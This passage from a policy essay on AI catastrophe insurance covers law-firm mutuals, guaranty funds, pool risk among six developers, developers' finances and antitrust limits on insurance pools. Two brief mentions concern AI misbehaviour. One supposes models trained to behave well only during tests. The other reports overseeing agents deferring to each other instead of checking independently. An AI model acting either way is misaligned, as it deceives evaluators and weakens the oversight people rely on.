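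The largest claims also have different causes from the more common ones. Baker and Swedloff report an analysis by Douglas Richmond, a loss-prevention specialist at Aon. Of 64 verdicts and settlements above $20 million, three were due to mistakes alone, while 45 involved dishonest clients. Of 67 recent cases between $3 million and $20 million, 33 were due to mistakes. Richmond suggests the difference is partly because the smaller cases include more small firms, where fewer colleagues check a lawyer's work. Still, a mutual that concentrated on its most frequent claims could miss the causes of the largest ones. An AI mutual could likewise become good at preventing chatbots' false statements but learn little about how a terrorist might misuse a model.

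### Why firms stay

ALAS reports that 98% to 100% of its members have renewed each year for 20 years. Many could save money by leaving, because ALAS charges every firm the same price per lawyer for the same cover, whatever its claims record. An executive at a commercial insurer estimated that a firm with ten years of very low claims could pay 30% to 35% less elsewhere.

The lawyers who spoke to Baker and Swedloff mostly said this was because a mutual would always be there. In the mid-1980s, total American premiums for most business liability insurance more than doubled in two years, even though companies got less cover for their money. A commercial insurer can leave a market like this, but a mutual exists only to serve its members. Members also trust it to pay claims without looking for excuses.

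BAR's members once protected themselves as a group from a sharp premium increase. Hank Greenberg, then chief executive of the insurer AIG, wanted to raise their premiums, but they had three-year policies, partly with AIG. According to one interviewee, Greenberg did not know about the three-year term. The firms kept the existing policies at the old price and soon replaced AIG.

Baker and Swedloff add an explanation that economists had overlooked. Lawyers value their independence and resent an outside company telling them how to run their firms, but they accept similar instructions from an insurer they own. AI developers might likewise tolerate inspections by a mutual that they would resist from a commercial insurer or the government.

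However, most lawyers in medium and large firms are not in a mutual. Some firms get stable cover through a broker and see no reason to spend partners' time on committees. A lawyer at one firm said many colleagues had not wanted to make the commitment ALAS required. This is a problem for a voluntary AI mutual, because the developers least willing to be inspected may most need inspection.

The law firms also share only small losses. In 2013, members paid the first $1.4 million of a claim themselves, on average, and reinsurers take over from ALAS above $5 million. Even if ALAS paid a full $5 million, that would be about $83 for each of its 60,500 lawyers. The largest settlement Richmond found was $108 million, while AIUC's estimate for an AI catastrophe is nearly a thousand times that. Law firms' willingness to subsidise their rivals is therefore weak evidence that AI developers would do so.

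### How insurers pay for a failed competitor

State guaranty funds are closer to Friedman's proposal, which is modeled on them. An insurer usually has to join a state's fund to do business there. In most states, the fund collects money only after an insurer becomes insolvent. It then charges the other members in proportion to the premiums they collect in the state for similar insurance, up to a yearly limit, often 1% or 2% of those premiums.

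Suppose an insurer fails and leaves $50 million of covered claims. The surviving insurers collect $2 billion a year in premiums, and the guaranty fund can charge them up to 2% of that each year, so it can raise $40 million in the first year and the other $10 million in the second. An insurer with 10% of the premiums pays $4 million and then $1 million. The fund also limits what it pays on most claims, so a customer with a very large claim may not receive all of it.

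The owners of the failed insurer can lose everything they invested, much as they would under Friedman's exhaustion threshold. But the guarantee may encourage insurers to take risks, because customers have less reason to avoid a weak company. An insurer collects premiums now and pays claims later, so selling policies is a way of borrowing from customers. Bohn and Hall found excessive premium growth at property and casualty insurers in the years before they became insolvent. *State Guaranty Funds Encourage Insurers to Take Excessive Risks*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of their work, warns that companies close to insolvency may be especially prone to this. However, rapid growth can ruin an insurer, so the pattern does not prove that the guarantee was responsible.

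A more direct test is whether insurers changed their behaviour when states introduced guaranty funds, mostly between 1969 and 1982. Mayers, Lee and Smith, in *Guaranty Funds and Risktaking*, found that property and liability insurers' investments became riskier afterwards, but the increase was statistically significant only for investor-owned companies. One likely reason is that a mutual's owners are its customers, so they gain less from gambling at customers' expense. This slightly favours a mutual for AI, although a mutual with thousands of customers is very different from one owned by five developers.

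Life insurers have a similar incentive. Brewer, Mondschean and Strahan (1993) compare them to savings and loan associations, American mortgage lenders whose depositors also had government protection. Many of these lenders made risky investments and failed in the 1980s.

The newest evidence suggests that guarantees affect customers less than these studies might imply. In *Market discipline and government guarantees*, Deng, Leverty and colleagues (2025) compared property and casualty insurance that states guarantee with insurance that they don't. Overall, the guarantees did little to weaken the link between an insurer's risk and its ability to attract business. The exception was insurers that lost an A− rating from AM Best, an important threshold in the industry. Their unprotected business then grew more slowly than their protected business, which suggests that the downgrade worried customers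 less if they had a guarantee.

This kind of moral hazard would be much weaker under Friedman's rule. People can avoid a weak insurer, but most victims of an AI catastrophe would not have chosen the developer that harmed them, so promising them compensation would not make them less careful. Some lenders and business customers might become less careful, but only if the rule protected them too.

The more important question for Friedman is whether paying for failed competitors makes insurers restrain one another. Comparing insurers before and after a guarantee can't settle this, because the guarantee also changes how customers behave. Comparing states would be more informative. Some let insurers deduct the fund's charges from their taxes, so taxpayers bear much of the cost, while others leave more of it with the insurers. If insurers took fewer risks where they bore more of the cost, that would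 support Friedman. But they might be restraining one another by lobbying for stricter regulation rather than by monitoring their rivals.

### Paying for a company without being able to exclude it

ALAS can turn away a careless law firm, and its members then owe nothing for that firm's mistakes. A healthy insurer, however, must help pay for a reckless competitor's failure, even though it may have no right to inspect the competitor's books. It can complain to the state regulator, but only the regulator can take away the competitor's licence.

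Trout's mutual would be more like ALAS, since it could refuse to insure a developer that did not meet its safety standard. The mandate would make refusal a serious threat, because the developer would have to find another strong insurer or stop the work that legally required cover. Without a mandate, the developer could carry on uninsured. The other members would not have to pay for its accidents, but the public would be no safer. If the law required the mutual to accept every developer, members would be in much the same position as insurers in a guaranty fund, though they could still inspect the developer and charge it more.

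Friedman's developers would have even less control if the law gave them no right to inspect one another. They could form a mutual and make inspections a condition of membership, but expelling a member would not end their liability for the harm it causes. In the earlier example, A owes $14 billion if E causes a $60 billion catastrophe. A would still owe that amount if the mutual had expelled E for refusing to fix a dangerous model, and the inspectors would have lost access to the developer they most needed to watch. E would know this and could ignore the threat of expulsion.

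A shared liability law could avoid this by requiring every developer to admit the pool's inspectors, whether or not it bought insurance from the mutual. The law would also need to let a government agency stop a developer that ignored the inspectors' findings, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did at Peach Bottom. Leaving this decision to an agency would prevent competitors from shutting one another down for commercial reasons. But Friedman's proposal would then depend more on the government, and Friedman relies on developers partly because the government is slow and lacks expertise.

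## Could a handful of developers pay for a catastrophe?

Large law firms can afford to share one another's losses because each claim is small, and insurers can afford to pay a failed competitor's claims because many companies split the bill. But a pool of frontier developers might have only six members, and a single claim could run to tens of billions of dollars.

### Why six members are too few

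A pool can cover its losses from premiums if each year's losses stay close to the average. Suppose a pool has *n* members, each with an independent probability *p* of causing a loss of the same size in a given year. The average number of losses is *np*, and the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year strays from the average, is √(*np*(1 − *p*)). Dividing the second by the first gives the pool's relative uncertainty:

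standard deviation ÷ mean = √((1 − *p*)/(*np*))

When *p* is 1%, the result is about 4 for six developers and about 1 for the 95 American reactors. A pool would need 9,900 members to bring it down to 0.1.

If each loss is $10 billion, six developers cause an average of $600 million of losses a year, but the pool loses nothing in about 94% of years and at least $10 billion in the rest. If the members paid in $600 million a year, they would need almost 17 years to save enough for one loss, and there is a 62% chance that a loss would happen in the first 16.

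A mutual can call on its members for whatever the fund lacks, so a small pool is still possible, but it depends much more on what members can pay after a disaster than on the premiums they paid before it. An equal share of one $10 billion loss would be about $1.7 billion.

### When one flaw strikes several members

The formula assumes that losses are independent. Suppose one flaw causes a $10 billion loss at each of three of the six developers, and none of the three can pay. The other three must then cover $30 billion, or $10 billion each. If one of them can pay only $4 billion, either the remaining two pay $13 billion each or the victims are not fully compensated.

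Recruiting more members would not help much. If the correlation between any two members' losses is ρ, the relative uncertainty of a pool of *n* members is √(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) times what it would be if losses were independent. With a correlation of 0.2, a loss at one developer raises the chance of a loss at any other from 1% to about 21%. The relative uncertainty is then 5.7 with six members and 4.5 with 95, and it would not fall below about 4.4 even with thousands.

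Nobody has measured this correlation for frontier developers, but it could have several sources. Developers rent computing power from a few large companies, and a break-in at one could expose several developers' models at once. Developers also copy one another's methods. If a popular training technique taught models to behave well only during tests, every developer that used it would have the same problem. A court could also create claims against all of them in a single ruling, for example by deciding that a chatbot is a product.

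AI agents from different developers might also fail together. Trout and colleagues describe a study in which two agents received the same scam and each correctly judged it fake. They then agreed with each other instead of checking independently, which left them overconfident about the security of the system they were overseeing. After a larger failure of this kind, victims might sue the developers of all the agents involved.

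The market is also concentrated, with three providers accounting for more than 80% of deployments of the general-purpose models that AI agents run on, Trout and colleagues report. In a developers' mutual, a defect in one provider's model would count as one member's loss. A flaw shared by all three is the greater danger. If members paid in proportion to their deployments, these three would normally contribute more than 80% of any bill. Without their contributions, the other companies, with less than 20% of the market between them, would have to pay for the damage the three had done.

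### What a developer could pay in late 2026

The table divides several past and possible losses equally among six developers. The figures for September 11 and the coronavirus pandemic come from Trout and colleagues and are in 2026 dollars.

| Loss | Cost | Share of each developer |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya cyberattack | $10 billion | $1.7 billion |
| September 11 attacks, lives and property only | $56 billion | $9.3 billion |
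| AI catastrophe, as estimated by AIUC | $100 billion | $16.7 billion |
| September 11 attacks, including lost output | $150 billion | $25 billion |
| Coronavirus pandemic, US health losses only | Over $10 trillion | Over $1.7 trillion |

A developer might not owe the full cost of a disaster. Most of the economic damage from September 11 came from frightened consumers changing their behaviour, and many states restrict claims for purely economic losses. Liability for a similar AI disaster might be closer to $56 billion than to $150 billion.

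Anthropic's prospectus gives an unusually detailed view of whether an independent developer could pay. The company had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). It then raised about $119.5 billion before expenses from its share sale and a private placement (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*). With roughly $240 billion, less whatever it has spent since the prospectus, it could pay its share of a $100 billion catastrophe, or even the whole amount. Even all six developers together could not pay for a pandemic.

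However, Anthropic has already promised much of this money to its suppliers. Tully counts $630 billion in contracts for computing power, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total at about $800 billion and the cash at $131 billion. The $81.3 billion that the company initially raised from the public covers only the first year of computing costs, according to Cirrone and Chu (2026), in *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills*. A $16.7 billion bill would use up enough of that money to cover about two and a half months of computing.

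Anthropic could not quickly replace the money from its earnings either. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, but it had only about $3.45 billion left from the first half after operating costs and capital spending. At that rate, it would need almost two and a half years to accumulate $16.7 billion.

These commitments matter most if the developer responsible for a catastrophe goes bankrupt. Suppose it has $240 billion and owes $100 billion to victims and $440 billion to suppliers. If both groups' claims rank equally, each group receives 44 cents on the dollar. The victims get $44 billion, even though the company had more than twice what it owed them. Suppliers could reduce their claims by renting the computers to someone else, unless the catastrophe had also destroyed demand for them. Customers might have claims too. Sellers reports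 that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to compensate others without limit.

Friedman's exhaustion threshold would therefore need a rule on whether victims are paid before suppliers. In this example, the other developers would owe nothing if victims were paid first and $56 billion if they were not.

### Why market value may not help

Developers' market values are much larger than their cash. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), and OpenAI was most recently seeking a private valuation of $1.25 trillion. But this wealth belongs to the shareholders, who do not owe the company's debts. A company can use it to pay victims only by selling new shares or borrowing from lenders who trust in its future.

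A developer worth $1.5 trillion could raise $100 billion by selling new investors about 6% of the company. If a catastrophe had cut its value to $150 billion, it would have to sell 40% to raise the same amount. Investors might refuse at any price, since their money would go to victims instead of paying for growth.

Share prices can fall quickly even without a catastrophe. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* that Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on November 19 and were below $83 five days later. The company lost about $250 billion in market value, more than it held in cash. The price recovered by the end of the month, but a mutual collecting money for victims might not be able to wait.

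Developers that had done nothing wrong would probably lose value at the same time. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophic AI failure could set off a stock sell-off and make credit harder to get. Customers might leave too. After September 11, insurers excluded terrorism from many policies, and some airlines and construction projects stopped because they could no longer get the insurance their lenders required. If insurers reacted to an AI catastrophe by excluding AI, many businesses would stop using it, and the surviving developers would lose revenue just as their retrospective premiums came due. Insurers' investments would also fall, even at insurers that had never sold an AI policy.

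### Whether a parent company would have to pay

Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, could pay a large bill, but a parent company does not normally owe its subsidiary's debts. American courts make exceptions, for example when the parent used the subsidiary to commit fraud or took part in the wrongdoing itself, but victims could not count on getting one.

Alphabet's case might not require an exception, because Google itself sells the Gemini models and has plenty of assets. But if the law charged only the company that developed a model, Alphabet would have a reason to move its riskiest work into a subsidiary with little money. The law could prevent this by treating the whole corporate group as the pool member, or by requiring a guarantee from the parent.

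It is harder to make outside investors pay. Microsoft, for example, was worth $3.8 trillion in November, according to ABC News. It could lose everything it has invested in OpenAI, but it would not owe OpenAI's victims anything merely because it held shares.

### Why rich and poor developers might both refuse

Suppose a giant with $200 billion and a start-up with $5 billion form a mutual. Each has a 1% chance a year of causing a $20 billion loss. They agree to split losses equally, and the giant covers whatever the start-up cannot pay. The table shows the average yearly cost to each, ignoring the very small chance that both cause a loss in the same year.

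| Who pays | Without the mutual | With the mutual |
|---|---|---|
| Giant | $200 million | $300 million |
| Start-up | $50 million | $100 million |
| Victims | $150 million | Nothing |

The mutual makes both companies worse off, because they now pay for losses that victims used to bear. The giant gets little in return for its promise to the start-up, which can contribute only $5 billion to the giant's losses. The start-up now goes bankrupt if either company causes a catastrophe, rather than only if it causes one itself. The giant would prefer to insure itself, which is why Trout would bar pure captives.

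The giant might still join if the mutual made the start-up safer. Suppose a catastrophe at the start-up would frighten customers and cost the giant $50 billion in future profits. If the mutual's inspections cut the start-up's yearly risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.8%, the giant's expected losses would fall by $100 million a year in profits and $30 million in payments. The total saving of $130 million is more than the extra $100 million the giant pays for membership.

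The main problem for a start-up is having to pay suddenly. An equal share of a $10 billion loss would take a third of its $5 billion, and investors might be unwilling to replace it so soon after a disaster. The mutual could demand collateral in advance, as NEIL does from members with weak credit, but the start-up would have less to spend on chips and salaries even in years without a loss. Charging members by size would reduce the start-up's bill but move most of the cost to the giant, which would then have even less reason to join.

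Trout's mutual mostly avoids these problems because it would insure each developer for only about $2 billion. Six members could split a full claim for about $333 million each. Even if one flaw led to full claims against three of them, the other three would owe $2 billion each. Friedman's rule could make developers pay far more, so it depends much more on their finances.

### Developers outside the pool

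An American law could require foreign developers to join the pool before selling AI services in the United States, much as many countries require visiting ships to carry liability insurance. This would work for a company that wanted American customers and had assets a court could seize, but not well for a foreign developer that published an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Such a developer might have no American sales to lose and no assets in the country.

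Open-weight models are difficult to insure even when their developers are willing to join. The developer cannot see how many people use the model, so the mutual has no good measure of exposure. The developer also cannot withdraw the model after discovering a flaw, and users can remove its safeguards. If a criminal altered a downloaded model and used it to cause a catastrophe, the developer might argue that the altered model was no longer the same product.

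Members would have to decide whether to cover damage caused by developers outside the pool. Covering it would mean paying for companies they could not inspect, but excluding it would leave those developers' victims with nothing from the pool. Members would also have higher costs than developers outside the pool, so some customers might switch to uninsured models.

### The layers proposed in July 2026

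*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes combining several sources of money because Trout and colleagues do not expect developers to cover the largest catastrophes alone. They think private insurers could pay for a loss in the low tens of billions of dollars, though it would strain them. They describe losses above about $50 billion as "societal-scale risks", which private markets can hardly insure. They do not settle how large each layer of funding should be.

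Private insurers would provide the first layer. They would also help set prices and handle claims, which they already have the staff to do.

A developers' mutual, with reinsurers as partners, would add more cover. With so few customers, it would need little sales or policy administration and could concentrate on engineering. Better safeguards would also reduce the capital it needed. It could pass some of its risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, though these make up only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

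Changes to liability law would support these layers. Trout and colleagues suggest adding Friedman's residual liability, but that money would come from the same companies that owned the mutual. Suppose six developers promised $20 billion to the mutual and could owe another $35 billion under Friedman's rule. Their obligations would total $55 billion, but victims would get only $30 billion if that was all the developers could raise.

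Scholars disagree about whether to limit or expand punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant rather than to compensate a victim. Limiting them would make developers easier to insure. Weil would expand them so that a developer pays for a disaster it narrowly avoided. If an accident had a 1% chance of turning into a $1 trillion catastrophe, a court could charge the developer $10 billion. Several developers could pay that amount, though none could pay $1 trillion after a catastrophe. But the court would have to estimate the 1% chance, which would be difficult.

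The government would provide the last layer and pay most of the bill for a very large catastrophe. Trout and colleagues argue that it already bears this risk, because nobody would believe a promise not to help after a disaster. If it committed itself in advance, it could set security requirements or charge premiums in return. The Price-Anderson system has earned the government a modest net profit. Agencies could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons.

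### Setting a price without past losses

Insurers can study a disaster that has never happened. For years, the federal government has required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. For example, the Treasury could describe an AI agent that disables payments at 1,000 banks for a week and ask each insurer how much it would have to pay. The answers would show which policies cover the event and whether a few insurers would bear most of the loss.

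Such an exercise estimates the size of a loss but provides little evidence of how likely it is. If the banking failure would cost $40 billion, the expected loss is $40 million a year at an annual probability of 0.1% and $400 million at 1%, so insurers who agree about the damage could still disagree tenfold about the premium.

Testing can help estimate the probability of smaller failures. Trout and colleagues recommend using an AI system's scores on realistic tasks as a partial substitute for records of past claims. But if an agent completes 10,000 independent tests without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%, at the 95% confidence level. At 100 million tasks a day, that would mean up to 30,000 serious failures daily. A catastrophe may also depend on a criminal's actions or on circumstances the testers did not imagine.

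Public records of AI incidents are not yet much help in estimating how often AI fails. Trout and colleagues tried to calculate an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven, using data from 2023 to 2025. Their sources measured such different things that they could not estimate a rate and could compare only how fast incidents and usage were growing.

A mutual could start with a rough price and correct it later, as the early shipowners' clubs did, but six developers would produce evidence very slowly. After 17 years without a catastrophe, the mutual would have 102 developer-years of experience. That record would still be consistent with a yearly risk of almost 3% for each developer, and the models would have changed many times by then, so the mutual would have to learn mainly from near-misses.

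Scenario exercises could be more useful for checking whether the mutual could pay. The mutual could suppose that one flaw struck its three largest members, and check whether the cash and commitments of the other three would cover the claims. It could then set its limits and collateral at a level those three could afford.

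## When does an insurance pool among competitors break antitrust law?

To run a pool, AI developers would have to agree on premiums, share information about their models and finances, and decide which companies may join. American law treats some agreements of this kind between competitors as crimes. A pool can often justify such agreements because it could not work without them. The justification is weaker when an agreement covers how members develop and sell AI rather than how they insure it.

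### What section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the law only to unreasonable restraints.

Courts condemn some agreements "per se", meaning without asking whether they did any harm. Felstead explains that these are usually agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. If three developers agreed to charge at least $20 a month for their chatbots, they could not defend themselves by showing that $20 was a fair price. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

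A court may also use the rule of reason for an agreement that looks like price-fixing or an output limit if the product could not exist without cooperation. College football teams have to agree on the rules of the game, so in 1984 the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to the NCAA's limits on televised games, though it still found the limits illegal. A developers' mutual could argue that it also offers a new product, since insurers will not sell $2 billion of catastrophe cover to one developer.

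The Justice Department can prosecute the worst violations. It can also bring civil cases, as can the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private companies. A private company that wins recovers three times its loss. Trout has suggested that the federal government could signal that it would not challenge a mutual, but that signal would not stop a state or an excluded competitor from suing.

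### Sharing losses and setting premiums

Sharing losses carries the least antitrust risk of anything a pool would do. Developers do not compete to sell insurance, so buying it together takes no choice away from their customers. Developers could settle on the same prices more easily if they shared a large part of their costs, but premiums would be a tiny fraction of the largest developers' revenue.

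Premiums are more dangerous because they could hide a price increase. Suppose a mutual of five equal developers charges $1 for every million words their models write, but needs only 10 cents and returns the other 90 cents in equal shares at year-end. A developer that sells another million words pays $1 and gets back only 18 cents. Each developer therefore has a reason to raise its prices, while the group gets back most of the premiums. The result is close to price-fixing, even though the developers have never discussed what to charge customers.

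Refunds could also hurt a small competitor. Suppose six members each pay $100 million more than the mutual needs, and it returns the $600 million in proportion to revenue. A start-up with 1% of the group's revenue gets back $6 million and loses $94 million, while a member with 40% gets back $240 million and gains $140 million.

Returning the surplus in proportion to the premiums paid would solve both problems. In the first example, the developer would get back 90 cents of its $1, and in the second, every member would get back its $100 million. The mutual should also have independent actuaries calculate the premiums and record their reasons, in case a court later asks why one member paid more than another.

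### Exchanging data and setting conditions of cover

To price a policy, a mutual needs to know how widely customers use a model, when the developer plans to release the next one, and what has gone wrong in testing. The first two facts would help competitors coordinate. If developer A learned that developer E would release nothing before the autumn, A could put off a price cut. A report of a near-miss is less sensitive, but it might reveal that a competitor's model has a new ability.

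The main safeguard is to let only the mutual's permanent staff see this information. Members would receive a description of the flaw and how to fix it, without usage figures or release dates. Engineers on loan from one developer should not see another's commercial plans, though this would limit how far the mutual could follow Trout's suggestion that members lend it staff.

Sharing only averages would offer little protection in such a small group. Until 2023, federal guidance for health care said the agencies would not normally challenge a survey of prices or costs if an independent body ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each figure combined at least five providers, none contributing more than 25%. Three companies account for more than 80% of deployments, so at least one must have more than 26%, and a survey weighted by deployments would exceed the 25% limit.

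A different danger is that established developers could make cover conditional on safety rules that newcomers cannot meet. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) presents antitrust experts' views on safety cooperation between AI companies. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

If the mutual insured only models whose developers monitored every use, it would exclude open-weight models, whose developers cannot do this. Monitoring would help catch criminals, but the mutual would be safer legally if it required a result, such as a maximum success rate for attackers in a standard test, and let developers choose how to achieve it. It should also be able to show that each condition reduces expected claims. Some open-weight developers would still fail to meet the conditions, but the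 mutual would have a better reason for refusing them.

### Refusing or expelling a developer

In the leading American case on expulsion, about 100 office-supply shops jointly owned a wholesaler. In 1978 they expelled one member, Pacific, without notice, a hearing or an explanation. Pacific could still buy from the wholesaler at the same price as members, but it lost its share of the profits, which had been about $10,000 in its last year, compared with Pacific's sales of about $7.6 million.

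An appeals court ruled that a cooperative's expulsion of Pacific Stationery was illegal per se (automatically) because Pacific had had no chance to contest it. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed this ruling in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers, Inc. v. Pacific Stationery and Printing Co.* (1985). It held that expelling a member is not illegal per se unless the cooperative has market power or exclusive access to something that companies need to compete. Pacific had not shown either, so the rule of reason applied despite the lack of a hearing.

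Whether an AI mutual would be as safe from antitrust liability as the wholesaler depends on what other insurance a developer could buy. An expelled developer might lose only a discount if membership were voluntary and commercial policies were available. But if customers would not deal with an uninsured developer and only the mutual sold enough cover, expulsion could ruin the developer, and a court might condemn the expulsion without weighing the mutual's reasons.

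A mutual would therefore be wise to publish its admission criteria, give written reasons for its decisions and allow an appeal to someone with no stake in the industry, even though the U.S. Supreme Court did not require a hearing. These steps would help the mutual prove that it had expelled a developer for ignoring a serious flaw rather than for cutting prices. They would also delay expulsions, so the mutual might need the power to suspend a developer's cover for a few weeks during an appeal.

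### Making cover depend on delaying a model

An agreement to delay models is the most likely to be illegal, because it can look like an agreement to restrict output. Felstead discusses a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which one developer's failed safety test would lead others to pause similar work. If each developer decided for itself whether to pause, there would be no agreement and little legal risk. A contract requiring them to pause would carry a considerable risk of being held illegal per se. If a law required the pause, obeying it would not violate antitrust law.

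A mutual would most resemble the version of the plan in which each developer separately hires the same auditor and promises to pause when the auditor says so. Felstead thinks courts might apply the rule of reason to this arrangement if the auditor were independent and used objective tests. But it could still work like a shared limit on output, because one developer's failed test would stop its competitors too.

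A mutual could reduce this danger by restricting only models that fail a test. If E's model fails, the mutual can refuse to insure it until E fixes it, as a fire insurer can refuse a building with faulty wiring. If A's model might have the same flaw, the mutual can test it too, but the mutual should not stop A from releasing a model that passes. A rule that no member may release more than one major model a year would be much harder to defend, since it would limit competition whether or not the models were dangerous.

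Courts have been hostile to the kind of defence developers might offer, that slower competition would itself make AI safer. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a society of professional engineers, which had banned competitive bidding and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court reasoned that the Sherman Act does not allow competitors to decide that competition is bad for the public. One expert who replied to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought this decision might prevent courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all.

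The mutual would have a better argument if it said it could not price a model without testing it. The delay would then be part of providing insurance and would last only as long as the tests. This would justify a month of testing before release, but not a six-month wait intended to slow the race between developers. The longer wait might do more for safety, so antitrust law seriously limits what a mutual could achieve without new legislation.

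Friedman's shared residual liability would raise the same problem. A law that made developer A pay for developer E's disasters would not by itself allow A, B, C and D to agree that E must slow down. Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption partly for this reason.

### What the insurance exemption protects

Insurers have a partial exemption from federal antitrust law. In 1944 the Supreme Court ruled that the Sherman Act applied to insurance, and Congress responded the next year with the McCarran-Ferguson Act. The act exempts "the business of insurance" to the extent that state law regulates it, but it does not exempt boycotts, coercion or intimidation.

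Courts decide whether a practice belongs to the business of insurance by asking whether it transfers or spreads a policyholder's risk, whether it is an integral part of the relationship between insurer and policyholder, and whether it involves only companies in the insurance industry. A mutual that shared losses and set premiums would have a good case on the first two questions. The third is more doubtful because the mutual's owners are AI developers, although they would be dealing with it as policyholders.

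An agreement about AI development would have a much weaker case for exemption from antitrust law. In 1979 the Supreme Court refused to exempt an agreement between a health insurer and pharmacies on the price of drugs for its policyholders. The agreement reduced the insurer's claims by lowering drug prices, but it did not spread any policyholder's risk. Delaying a dangerous model would also reduce claims without spreading risk. A mutual could argue that testing a model before insuring it is integral to the policy, but this argument would not extend to an agreement among its members on when to release their models.

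The main case on boycotts by insurers is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993). Nineteen states alleged that four large insurers had tried to narrow the standard liability policy drafted by ISO, the organisation behind the AI exclusions of 2026. Among other changes, the insurers wanted to remove cover for sudden pollution. When ISO's committees refused, the four allegedly persuaded reinsurers in the United States and London not to reinsure policies written on the unchanged forms. ISO then gave in to some of the demands.

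The Court divided five to four on what counts as a boycott. The majority held that reinsurers may jointly refuse to cover a policy whose terms they dislike, because those terms determine what they will have to pay. Reinsurers engage in a boycott if they also refuse unrelated business to force the other side to agree. The states had alleged that some reinsurers threatened to stop reinsuring even policies whose terms they accepted, so most of the claims could go ahead.

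Under this test, an AI mutual could refuse to insure a model until its developer fixed a flaw in it. Also refusing to insure the developer's other, safer models might be a boycott, unless the flaw showed that the whole company was badly run. It would be worse if members that rent out computing power refused to supply a developer until it joined the mutual. That would be much like refusing to sell food to Captain Boycott, because renting out computing power is unrelated to the insurance.

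Moving the mutual to Bermuda or London would not exempt it from the Sherman Act. The London reinsurers argued that British law allowed their conduct, but the U.S. Supreme Court said they could have obeyed both countries' laws because British law did not require that conduct. A foreign mutual might also find it harder to show that state law regulated it. Even an exempt American mutual could still face a case under state antitrust law.

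### What the Liability Risk Retention Act permits

The Liability Risk Retention Act of 1986 makes it easier to set up a mutual but does not exempt its members from antitrust law. It allows businesses with similar liabilities to own an insurer called a risk retention group. The group needs a licence from only one state and can then insure its members nationwide, free from most of the other states' insurance rules. ALAS, the largest of the law-firm mutuals, is a risk retention group.

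Frontier developers would probably qualify, since they face similar claims. The group could cover their liability to others but not damage to their own data centres. It could not join the state guaranty funds, so other insurers would not pay its claims if it failed. A state that required insurance for a licence could decide whether the group's policies were good enough.

The Act bars a group from excluding a company solely to give its members a competitive advantage. The word "solely" makes this protection weak, since members that rejected a start-up partly to protect their own sales could usually find a safety reason as well.

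### Why Europe tolerated the shipowners' clubs

European antitrust officials have examined the protection and indemnity clubs three times since the 1980s. The clubs compete for shipowners' business but share their largest claims, so they needed rules to stop one another from offering unrealistically low prices. The clubs' own *International Group Agreement 1985* (International Group of P&I Clubs, 1985) explains that when one member of a mutual pays too little, the others must make up the difference.

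The main rule prevented a club from offering a shipowner a lower price than the shipowner's current club. After the Commission objected, the clubs allowed a lower offer if the shipowner accepted it by 30 September, almost five months before the new insurance year. The Commission then exempted their agreement for ten years in 1985. *Commission Decision of 12 April 1999* (1999) shows that the change achieved little. Between 1986 and 1994 shipowners made at least 145 requests under the new procedure, and only one led to a move. September was too early to estimate a price accurately, and a club that quoted too low a price could lose the other clubs' reinsurance for that ship for two years.

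In 1997, after a complaint from Greek shipowners, the Commission objected to several of the clubs' rules. The clubs changed them before the 1999 decision.

| Rule | Objection | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Every club offered the same cover, up to about $18 billion | Shipowners could not choose less | The common minimum fell to about $4.25 billion, and clubs could offer more or less outside the pool |
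| Clubs could not undercut a ship's current club | Clubs could not compete on price | Clubs could compete on administrative costs and had to publish them as a share of income |
| Clubs had no objective conditions for reinsuring commercial insurers | Clubs could shut out competitors | Clubs adopted conditions, written reasons and a right of appeal to arbitrators |

The Commission accepted the sharing of claims because no club could offer so much cover alone. Brokers and reinsurers told it that an insurer covering 30% of the world's tonnage could buy about $1.5 billion of reinsurance, and one covering 45% could buy $2 billion. Buying more than $3 billion required covering more than half of the world's tonnage, and the largest club had about 16%. Only one pool could be that large, so the clubs gave up no competition by forming it.

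The European Commission also accepted some control over prices, because no club would share claims with a competitor that charged less for the same shared cover. However, the pricing rule applied to the whole cost of claims, including those below $5 million, which each club paid itself and which made up 82% of claims by value. The Commission found that this went further than sharing required, but it exempted the rule for another ten years because separating the shared and unshared parts of a price would have been unworkable.

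The Commission said it would revoke the exemption if the clubs' combined market share exceeded twice the minimum needed to provide the cover. If 40% of the world's ships had become enough for one pool, the clubs' 89% could have supported two competing pools. The same reasoning would favour splitting six AI developers into two mutuals if three were enough to support one, but even six are too few to spread their risks well.

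In 2010 the Commission opened a third investigation, on its own initiative. It covered the limits on price competition, the release calls that departing members pay and commercial insurers' access to the clubs' reinsurance, according to the International Group of P&I Clubs' *Review by the European Commission*. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2012) reported that the Commission had questioned shipowners, brokers and insurers but had not found enough evidence to confirm its concerns. The Commission closed the case without ruling that the rules were lawful.

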